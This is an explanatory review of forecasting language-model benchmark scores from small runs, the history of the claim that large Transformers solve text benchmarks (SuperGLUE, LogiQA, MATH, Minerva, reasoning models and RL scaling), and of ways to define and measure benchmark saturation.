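Once a large training run has started, its early scores help predict its final ones. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to make these forecasts instead of choosing a formula. The network has 19.5 million parameters and learned from 144 published training runs, each of which recorded accuracy on 66 tasks over time. Its inputs are a run's accuracies so far and the individual probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 words of ordinary text, rather than a single average loss.

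The network was given the first 20% of a new run and predicted the scores over the other 80%, so its longest forecasts reached five times the compute used in that first portion. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a sigmoid fitted separately to each task. The sigmoid had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues gave it the true later losses, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

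About 90% of the improvement came from learning from past accuracy curves, and about 10% from the word-by-word probabilities. A version given the average loss did no better than one given no loss data. The sigmoid's errors were about four times as large on model families outside the training data as on new runs of familiar models. One of these families was not a pure Transformer, and the network still gave better forecasts for it than the sigmoid did.

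The network also gives a range for each forecast, which should contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time. Given the start of two runs, the network picked the one that would finish with the higher score in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoid. BoolQ remained difficult to forecast, with an average error of 5.3 points. All 66 tasks have a fixed set of answers, so the results may not apply to mathematics or programming, where a model writes its own answers.

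Patel and colleagues looked for a better intermediate quantity than loss on ordinary text. A model that can't solve a problem may still give high probability to each important step of a good solution, given the previous steps. They ran models over solutions written by stronger models and recorded, for example, how often the next token in the solution was among the model's top five guesses. They combined 10 such measures with 8 ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 candidate quantities, which they call proxy metrics.

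They tested the idea on saved copies of one model, OLMo-3-7B, and ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used the copies from the first 80,000 training steps to choose a proxy and fit a curve, then predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on validation loss and 5.5 for a sigmoid based on compute, the kind Owen used.

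The proxies had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. They did better on average mainly because their worst errors were smaller. Their largest error was 6.9 points, while each of the other methods missed one benchmark by about 13 points. The compute curve was almost exactly right on the benchmark where the proxies did worst. On HellaSwag, the loss curve overshot the final score by 9 points, even though every method had fitted the early copies well.

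These averages come from one training run of one model, with a single final score per benchmark, so they could differ considerably for another model. Patel and colleagues also extrapolated proxies for hard tests, such as competition mathematics, to about four times the compute, but they forecast only the proxy values and did not predict the resulting accuracy.

The evidence for proxies is stronger when a developer only needs to know which of several options is best, as is often the case. Across 18 models and six hard reasoning benchmarks, rankings from a combination of proxies had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' true order, compared with 0.36 for rankings from loss on web text. The combination was chosen without using these six benchmarks.

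### Forecasting from scores of zero

Except for the proxies, these methods get little information from a model that fails every question. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes the test easier by giving each model part of the solution as a hint. It measures how the model's score rises as the hint gets longer, then extrapolates back to the score without one.

They tried three kinds of hint. One shows the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. In the third, a stronger model that has seen the solution acts as a teacher. The program adds the teacher's preferences for each next token to the model's own, with a weight that sets the hint's strength.

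For the models they studied, a stronger hint raised scores in much the same way as more training. Suppose that showing half the solution helps as much as 30 times the compute. A model trained with 10²⁰ operations and given half the solution then scores about the same as one with 3 × 10²¹ and no hint, so the small model reveals something about the larger one. The fitted formula puts both influences into one sigmoid:

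accuracy = the larger of F and B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, and H is the strength of the hint. B and A are the bottom and top of the sigmoid, and F is a floor for models that are still too weak to show progress. The ratio β₂ / β₁ converts between hint strength and scale. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

The clearest trial used Delphi, a series of models trained the same way with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Below 10²² operations, the models solved only 0.5% to 2% of GSM8K problems. When shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upward scored above 7%. Van Adrichem and colleagues used hints from a teacher and only the models with up to 10²⁰ operations to predict the largest model's score, a thousandfold extrapolation, and came within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary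 sigmoid fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when fitted to models with up to 10²² operations.

Across Delphi and several families of published chat models, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary sigmoid fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% on a mathematics competition where the largest model scored 12%. The forecast made with hints missed by 3 points. The main comparison leaves out families whose members all scored above zero without hints, so the 21-point error comes from the cases where ordinary forecasts are least accurate.

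Repeating the small runs made the teacher method's forecasts much more accurate. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained three versions of most Delphi models from different random starting points and averaged their scores. With only one version of each, the method's error, averaged over nine choices of which models to include in the fit, rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

The best results also depended on a suitable teacher, which has to share the model's tokenizer. Forecasts for the chat models were poor when the teacher came from the same family. The two simpler kinds of hint need no teacher, but on Delphi one gave forecasts that were too low and the other too high, and only their average was accurate. Delphi was the only series in the study designed for this kind of work, and it has only one model at the largest size.

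### Conditions for a reliable forecast

The published results cover very different distances.

| Forecast | Extrapolation in compute | Tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, two steps | 3,800 times | 1 benchmark | Slightly too low |
| GPT-4, pass rates | About 1,000 times | Part of HumanEval | Described as very accurate |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 times | 12 benchmarks | 1.5 to 2.0 points |
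| Hu and colleagues | Up to 5 times, within a run | 66 tasks | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | 18 times, within a run | 10 benchmarks | 2.4 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, with a teacher | 1,000 times | GSM8K | Under 3 points |

An error of about 2 points seems achievable for short extrapolations on familiar benchmarks. The long forecasts show that a thousandfold extrapolation can succeed, but there are too few of them to estimate how often it fails. Companies are also more likely to publish a forecast that worked. In the academic studies, the researchers tested their formulas on existing scores that they had left out of the fit. This is a fair test of a formula, but it is easier than predicting the score of a model nobody has trained.

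Forecasts from small models also depend on the large model being trained in a similar way. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which trained over 500 models, selected web pages that resembled practice questions from ten benchmarks. Models trained on these pages reached a given average score with 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute than with the best existing ways of selecting data. A forecast based on one collection of text could therefore misjudge the compute needed by that factor if the developer switches to another. The best selection also changed with scale. Small models did best on the 3% of the text most similar to the benchmarks, while the trend suggested about 30% for models trained with 10²³ operations, so a developer who follows it will change the data between the small runs and the large one.

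Meta found a more extreme case. When its researchers added practice problems from GSM8K at the end of training, the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved by 24%, but the 405-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Forecasting the large model from small ones trained like this would have given much too high a score. (Meta did not use the practice problems in the released models.)

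Most of these methods predict the score of a model that has only learned to continue text. Krajewski and colleagues warn that later training on instructions or human preferences can change accuracy in ways their formula doesn't cover. Reasoning at length before answering can do the same, because the score then also depends on test-time compute.

A forecast is most trustworthy when the small models already score clearly above chance, or when hints or solution-based measures give a usable signal from weaker ones. The developer should keep the data, training method and test format the same, and train several copies of each small model. The developer should also hold back the largest of the small runs and check whether the others predict its score, because Lourie and colleagues found that a regular trend in one experiment may be missing from the next. If they do, it is reasonable to forecast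 the score of a model ten times larger. For a model a thousand times larger, the developer should expect a wide range of possible scores. Of the methods in the table, only the network built by Hu and colleagues has a tested estimate of its own uncertainty.

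## The claim that enormous Transformers solve most text benchmarks

By 2021, larger models had set many records on language benchmarks. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that few natural language benchmarks were left to solve, and that enormous Transformers trained on massive datasets could now solve most text-based tasks, though not mathematics. They introduced MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to get 40% of them right, but a model with 62 billion parameters passed that score a year later.

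### The evidence in 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues gave SuperGLUE, a collection of English reading and reasoning tasks, as an example of a benchmark that developers had solved simply by training enormous Transformers. They expected a few more orders of magnitude of scaling to be enough to solve HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They also plotted the accuracy of models of several sizes on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, and concluded that larger models would reach human level relatively soon if the trend continued.

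They also gave GPT-3 a pattern-completion test on which people's scores correlate with IQ. A typical item is to give the next letter in "a, a, z, c, y, e, x". GPT-3 did very badly with letters, but when the researchers replaced them with numbers, it got about 40% of the hardest items right, compared with an average of around 20% for people.

The paper cited the scaling laws of Kaplan, Henighan and their colleagues to show that gains from scale were predictable. But those laws mostly describe loss, and accuracy on a given benchmark follows loss much less regularly, so the claim has to be checked one benchmark at a time.

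### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, released in 2018, averages a system's scores on nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on it. Their crowdworkers, who were not experts and learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, averaged 87.1. The best system scored 70.0 when GLUE came out and 83.9 by late May 2019. By early July, another system had reached 88.4.

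In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) put together a harder, eight-task replacement for GLUE. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and chose the rest from about 30 proposals, looking for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but systems at the time could not. They expected significant progress to require substantive innovations in areas such as learning from fewer examples.

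Systems passed the human average in about 20 months. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported that a model built at Microsoft scored 89.9 at the end of December 2020, against 89.8 for people. Several DeBERTa models combined scored 90.3. The table breaks down the combined models' score by task, giving the average for tasks with two measures.

| Task | What it asks | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
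| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Judge whether a speaker is committed to a claim | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Pick the more plausible cause or effect | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark every correct answer to a question about a paragraph | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a news story | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text implies another | 93.6 | 93.2 |
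| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 90.3 |

People were still ahead on five of the eight tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that a higher average did not mean that AI had surpassed people on every task. DeBERTa's average was higher only because of MultiRC. Without that task, people would average 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3.

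The human score on MultiRC is also one of the least trustworthy. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, note that it came from four annotators whose pay is unknown, and that their 18.2% error rate is high for a true-or-false task. On ReCoRD, another task where DeBERTa beat the human score, the crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. For most of the tasks, the human baseline comes from only 100 items, which for BoolQ is 3% of the test set used to score systems. Tedeschi and colleagues also found errors and ambiguous items in the answer keys. These flaws can favor systems, because a system can learn an answer key's patterns from the training examples, while a person who disagrees with the key loses points.

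Size clearly helped DeBERTa, but "simply training enormous Transformers" is a poor description of how it beat Google's T5. DeBERTa had 1.5 billion parameters, while T5 had 11 billion and scored 89.3. Pengcheng He and colleagues had changed how the attention operation handles word positions, and had added small disturbances to the input during fine-tuning to make the model more robust. They still credited the jump past the human score to training a larger version of DeBERTa, and a system built on T5 also passed the human score, with 90.2.

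### What "solve" meant

Hendrycks and colleagues never defined "solve". For SuperGLUE it meant that a system fine-tuned on training examples for each task had beaten a rather modest human baseline, on average, on the benchmark's own questions. By this standard the claim was largely right about English reading tests. By 2023, according to Tedeschi and colleagues, the human baseline ranked 8th on SuperGLUE, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. On RACE, a set of English exam questions from Chinese schools, people were almost 20 points behind the best system.

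The claim was less accurate for other kinds of text tasks. On XTREME, which tests whether systems can transfer skills across dozens of languages, people were still 8 points ahead of the best system in 2023. On MathQA, a set of math word problems, people scored 87% and the best system scored 54.2%.

Meeting the standard was also weak evidence of general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* describes how the creators of GLUE and SuperGLUE presented them as tests of general-purpose language understanding, which suggested that success on them was progress toward understanding language as a whole. But ChatGPT, tested without examples or task-specific training, scored only 58.0 on COPA, a SuperGLUE task where guessing between the two options would give 50. He et al., who developed DeBERTa, wrote that it was by no means at the human level of language understanding,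 because people can take on a new task with little or no demonstration.

### LogiQA and HumanEval

*LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) collects 8,678 questions that experts wrote to test people's logical reasoning. One question is which person is from Shanghai and has a master's degree, given a few facts about who knows whom. The best models of 2020 did far worse than people.

Progress on LogiQA was slower than the 2021 paper predicted. *Bridging Technology and Humanities* (2025) still described most large language models as far below human level on it. It tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and found it slightly less accurate than OpenAI's o1-preview, another such model. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists an expanded version of LogiQA as a widely used test, which is weak evidence that large models had not solved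 it long before.

Results on other logic tests suggest that training for reasoning mattered a great deal. On the puzzles of *ZebraLogic* (2025), OpenAI's o1 scored 81.0% and DeepSeek-R1 78.7%, against 36.2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, which did not have this training. The models also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to this training. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports scores of 83% to 95% for reasoning models on one type of question from a newer test.

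A better score on LogiQA also wouldn't necessarily mean that a model is better at logic. The questions come from the Chinese civil service exam, and *DivLogicEval* (2025) points out that they can also require common sense, so a model might improve just by knowing more about the world.

The prediction for HumanEval has better support. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 showed that pass rates on at least part of the benchmark rose predictably with compute, which is the kind of reliable scaling Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind.

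### The exception for mathematics

MATH has 12,500 problems from US high school competitions, of which 5,000 are for testing. They cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. One problem is to count the different pairs of marbles that can be drawn from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles (the answer is 7). Each problem comes with a worked solution, but a program marks only the final answer, checking for an exact match after standardizing the notation.

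The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Even on the easiest level, the best model got about 15% right.

For comparison, six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right (40%), and three others got 13, 14 and 15. The remaining two got 18 (90%). One of them was a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who lost points only through arithmetic slips. The researchers called this a rough comparison, and four of the six students had co-written the paper.

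### Where 10³⁵ parameters came from

Hendrycks and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on a large set of easier mathematics exercises, then fine-tuned them on MATH. Accuracy hardly rose with model size.

| Parameters | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

They assumed that each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points. The first and last rows are enough to reproduce their estimate. Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters is 1.18 tenfold increases (log₁₀ 15 = 1.18) and raises accuracy by 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the 33.1 points between 6.9% and 40% takes about 26 more tenfold increases, which gives 1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶, or about 10³⁵ parameters. GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters.

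The calculation is extremely sensitive to small changes in scores. A gap of 1.5 points on a 5,000-problem test is only 75 problems, and chance alone could plausibly move it by a point in either direction. The same method gives about 10²⁵ parameters with a gap of 2.5 points and about 10⁸⁷ with a gap of 0.5 points. The paper's results for GPT-3 with solved examples in the prompt, 3.0% at 13 billion parameters and 5.2% at 175 billion, give about 10²⁹.

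All of these figures are so large that the noise does not change the conclusion that relying on size alone was impractical. Assuming a straight line is a bigger problem, because all four scores lie at the very bottom of the range, where a sigmoid is nearly flat.

The estimate also assumes that only the number of parameters changes. In the paper's other experiments, training on a set of easier exercises called AMPS was more effective than adding parameters. AMPS contained over 100,000 problems from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million generated by computer. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters that trained on AMPS scored 5.4%. A GPT-3 model 130 times its size, fine-tuned on MATH without AMPS, did about as well, with 5.2% or 5.6% (the paper gives both figures). But more mathematics text did not automatically help, since adding questions and answers from a mathematics forum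 to AMPS lowered one model's score from 6.2% to 6.0%.

Fine-tuning the largest GPT-2 model on worked solutions as well as answers raised its accuracy from 6.3% to 6.9%. But when Hendrycks and colleagues asked this model to write out a solution before answering, its accuracy fell to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes led to more mistakes, because the model continued from its own faulty steps. They expected that writing out steps could raise accuracy once models became more reliable.

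### Minerva

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) introduced Google's Minerva models, the largest of which scored 50.3% on MATH. The previous published record was 6.9%, from 2021, and forecasters had expected much slower progress.

The researchers started with Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and trained them further on technical text. They gathered 17.5 billion tokens of web pages containing mathematics and 21 billion tokens of scientific papers. The usual software for cleaning web pages can garble formulas, so they developed a process that kept the notation intact.

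Minerva did not need fine-tuning on MATH. The prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, and the model then wrote its own solution, up to 512 tokens long, without a calculator. By 2022, having the model write out its steps was standard.

The last technique was majority voting. The model wrote up to 256 solutions to each problem, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the most common final answer was taken as its answer. This works because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right. If a model finds the right answer in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a single attempt will usually be wrong, but a vote over enough attempts will almost always be right.

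A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected the 62-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 problems and estimated that 8% of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning, and 30% at the hardest level. They also found little evidence that Minerva had memorized the problems. Neither effect is large enough to explain a rise from 6.9% to 50.3%.

### How much came from size, data and voting

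The published scores on MATH allow a partial breakdown.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Increasing size alone, from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, raised PaLM's score by only 7.3 points. Applying the 2021 method to PaLM's smallest and largest models gives an estimate of roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ parameters for a score of 40%. That is far below 10³⁵, but a model of that size is still far beyond what any developer could build.

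Technical text made a larger difference. It added 12.6 points to the smallest model's score, which then beat that of the largest PaLM model despite the smaller model having less than a sixtieth of the parameters. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, the extra training of the largest Minerva model on 26 billion tokens took about 8 × 10²² operations, or only roughly 3% of the compute used to train PaLM.

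Model size and technical training text each raised scores more when combined with the other. The same increase in parameters added 19.5 points among the Minerva models, compared with 7.3 among the PaLM models, even though the largest Minerva model had trained on far less technical text than the others. The technical text added 24.8 points to the largest model's score, about twice its effect on the smallest model. The improvement therefore can't be divided into fixed shares for size and data.

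Voting added between 11 and 17 points, in return for up to 256 times as much computation per problem.

The prompt showed every model worked solutions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of writing solutions step by step. The fall from 6.9% to 5.3% in 2021 suggests that the benefit depends on how capable the model already is. Lewkowycz and colleagues compared the two smaller Minerva models on 216 problems where both had a clear favorite answer and only one was right. The 62-billion-parameter model was right on 201 of these. The smaller model's mistakes were mostly bad reasoning or wrong calculations, the kinds of errors that compound from one step to the next.

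### Reasoning models

By 2025, the leading models could solve nearly all the problems in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) lists scores of 97.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 98.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Both are reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. GPT-4.1, which does not, scored 91.3%, so the long reasoning accounts for at most the last few points. Newer models of both kinds had also benefited from years of other improvements in data and training.

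Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers and rewards the correct ones. Training then makes the tokens in better solutions more probable and those in worse ones less probable. In a simple version, a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the adjustment is the reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each of the 4 gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every adjustment is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The model must therefore already be able to solve some problems occasionally, which is one reason ordinary training still matters.

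The first well-documented reinforcement learning runs used little compute compared with the ordinary training that preceded them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the compute for its ordinary training. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, using 3.75% more compute for ordinary training would lower the reducible loss by less than 1%. Developers soon used much more compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

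### A scaling curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether developers could predict the results of this training as they predict loss. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that learned from about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and measured the pass rate on them, with 16 attempts at each. The pass rate followed a sigmoid:

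R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, with a limit of 60%, a C_mid of 5,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. It reaches 45% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 10,000 and 58.6% after 100,000. The last tenfold increase in compute adds 8.6 points, and any further increase could add at most 1.4.

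The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the pass rate up to 45,000. These forecasts extrapolate compute by a factor of two or three, much less than the thousandfold forecasts made for ordinary training. They also apply to held-back problems of the same kind as the training problems. Scores on AIME, a separate competition, rose along with the pass rate, but the curve does not predict them. In some runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-back problems still rose.

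The limit A depends on how the developer trains the model. The best combination of methods had a limit of 61%. In one experiment, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the limit from 52% to 61%. Three repeats of the same run suggested a margin of error of about 2 points, so the 9-point gain is real. The gain was much smaller when the rest of the improved method was already in place. Most other choices affected how fast the model approached the limit more than the limit itself.

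Some methods looked better in short runs but ended up worse. Increasing the maximum solution length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the limit on performance. Larger batches had a similar effect. A developer who compared methods only over a few thousand GPU-hours could easily choose the wrong one.

A bigger starting model also helped. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has about 109 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, had a much higher limit than the 8-billion-parameter model and passed its results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Scaling the starting model therefore remains useful, even though reinforcement learning can now be scaled too.

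Most of this research is recent, and there is no settled rule for dividing a budget comparable to the Chinchilla study's 20 tokens per parameter. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of attempts in each batch the same. This made almost no difference, though they thought it might with much larger batches. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) is about how best to scale the compute used to generate attempts.

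### Spending compute on the answer

Test-time compute can make up for a smaller model, but only to some extent. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so generating 256 solutions with the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model takes about 30 times as much computation as generating one solution of the same length with the 540-billion-parameter model. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 43.4% with 256 solutions, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 33.6% with one. But the 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.4% with 256 solutions, below the 27.6% that the 62-billion-parameter model reached with one, despite using about 35 times as much computation.

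Voting also has diminishing returns. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 solutions per problem gave 97% of the accuracy they got with many more. Once the most common answer is clear, further attempts don't change it, even if it is wrong.

The share of problems that the model answers correctly at least once keeps rising for longer than the score from voting. For the 62-billion-parameter model, it was 84.5% with 256 attempts, almost twice the voting score. Some of these correct answers were lucky results of faulty reasoning, but the researchers estimated that the share would still be above 68% without them. The model could find many correct solutions that were not selected by voting, and a better way of recognizing them would have raised the score without any change to the model.

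A vote uses the extra compute to combine separate attempts, whereas a reasoning model can use it to build on its earlier work and correct it. Khatri and colleagues' standard setup allowed 12,288 tokens of thinking per attempt, 24 times the maximum length of a Minerva solution. Reinforcement learning rewards any use of those tokens that leads to correct answers, which may be why writing at length now helps models, although it hurt GPT-2.

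### Was the claim right?

The first half of the 2021 claim fairly described English reading benchmarks, if "solve" means beating a weak human baseline after fine-tuning. But it overstated the importance of model size and was premature about LogiQA.

On mathematics, Hendrycks and colleagues were right that larger versions of the same models would not be enough. PaLM had more than three thousand times as many parameters as the 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2, but without extra training on technical text it scored only 3.4 points higher on the test. The researchers called for "new algorithmic advancements", and developers did need new methods. However, the first large gains came from training on carefully prepared text and taking a simple vote among a model's answers, which are hardly algorithmic breakthroughs. Reinforcement learning for reasoning fits the description better, but it became important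 only after models had passed 50%.

The paper's estimate applied only if the trend continued and nothing but size changed, so Minerva does not refute it. But many readers would take a requirement of 10³⁵ parameters to mean that MATH would stay hard for a long time, and that forecast was badly wrong. The score on MATH passed 40% within about a year and 97% within four.

The LogiQA and MATH predictions both extrapolated a trend in model size, and they erred in opposite directions. In both cases, methods changed before models came close to the sizes in the extrapolation.

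## How saturation is defined and measured

The five best models on MATH-500 in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and almost anyone would call that benchmark saturated. Other cases are less clear because researchers use the word to mean three different things: that models have matched human performance, that they are close to the maximum score, or that the test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

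### Human level, high scores and lost separation

Matching human performance is the easiest milestone to explain, but it is a poor measure of whether a test is still useful. DeBERTa beat people on MultiRC, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, but still had 24 points left to gain. Whether a model matches people also depends on who takes the test. On MATH, Minerva beat one of the six students but scored far below the best. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation, partly because many benchmarks have no reliable human scores.

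Saturation can be defined by a score cutoff near the maximum, which is simple to apply. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested 41 models on recognizing what a user wants, counts a benchmark as saturated when more than half the models score above 80%. On SNIPS, which has only seven categories, 32 models scored above 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but very poorly on other benchmarks, so the cutoff identified a test that was too easy.

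But the 80% threshold is arbitrary. On a test with 10,000 questions, models that score 82% and 95% are both above it, yet they differ by 1,300 correct answers. A large test can separate models even closer to the maximum, since a model that scores 97% makes 300 errors and one that scores 99.5% makes 50. The rule also depends on which models the researchers include. Adding two dozen weak models would make SNIPS count as unsaturated, though the test would be no harder.

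Akhtar and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If they are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

The definitions classify LiveBench, a benchmark whose creators regularly update the questions, differently. Its five best models scored within 1.1 points of each other, at about 79%. It is unsaturated by the 80% cutoff, but it can hardly rank those models. It has stagnated under the two conditions, unless its ceiling is close to 79%. The distinction matters because a saturated test needs a harder replacement, while a stagnated one may become useful again.

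### The plateau on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. It is unrelated to ARC Challenge, the science benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid.

In the first public competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the 100 private puzzles. Four years later the record was only 33%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary language models did much worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that developers had scaled up their base models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. (Until 2024, most of the leading systems searched through large numbers of small programs for one that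 fitted the examples.)

Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle, so the puzzles were sound and the ceiling was 100%. All the 2020 entries combined solved 49%, so even that year's methods could do better than the record score suggested.

Scores began to climb when developers used methods that adapt to each puzzle while solving it. In the 2024 competition, the MindsAI team reached 55.5% with test-time training, which fine-tunes a model on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. That December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported 75.7% for a preview version of o3. The model scored 87.5% with 172 times as much test-time compute.

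OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize, the organization behind the competition, had not tested a version without that training, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format. But scores kept rising, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% in December 2025, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). That is about the same as the two human testers' scores, although the models were tested on a different set of 100 hidden puzzles.

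Chollet and colleagues had interpreted the plateau as a sign that models were memorizing more without getting better at unfamiliar problems. The way the plateau ended fits that interpretation reasonably well, because the large gains came with methods that used more computation on each puzzle. This is not proof, since OpenAI had not published how o3 worked.

In slides presenting *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) use ARC-AGI-1 as their example of stagnation that can end after a breakthrough. The example doesn't quite match their definition of saturation, which concerns whether the best systems of a given time can be told apart. The competition history mainly shows that the record rose slowly. Still, anyone who had dropped the benchmark in early 2024 because scores were barely moving would have missed the jump that followed.

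### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues use an index, S, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how hard it is to tell the best models apart. They calculate it from only the number of test items, n, and the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, as fractions.

Any score on a finite test is partly luck, because a different sample of questions would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is the typical size of that luck, and for a score s the usual formula is √(s(1 − s) / n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with an effective test size of n^0.5, so that 10,000 items count as 100. The standard error of the gap between the two models is then:

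SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^0.5 )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and R gives the index:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

If the best and fifth-best models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, S falls toward 0. The paper sorts benchmarks into five categories by S. The last column of this table gives the category boundaries in standard errors.

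| Saturation | S | Gap between first and fifth model, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | Up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | Below 0.01 | More than 2.15 |

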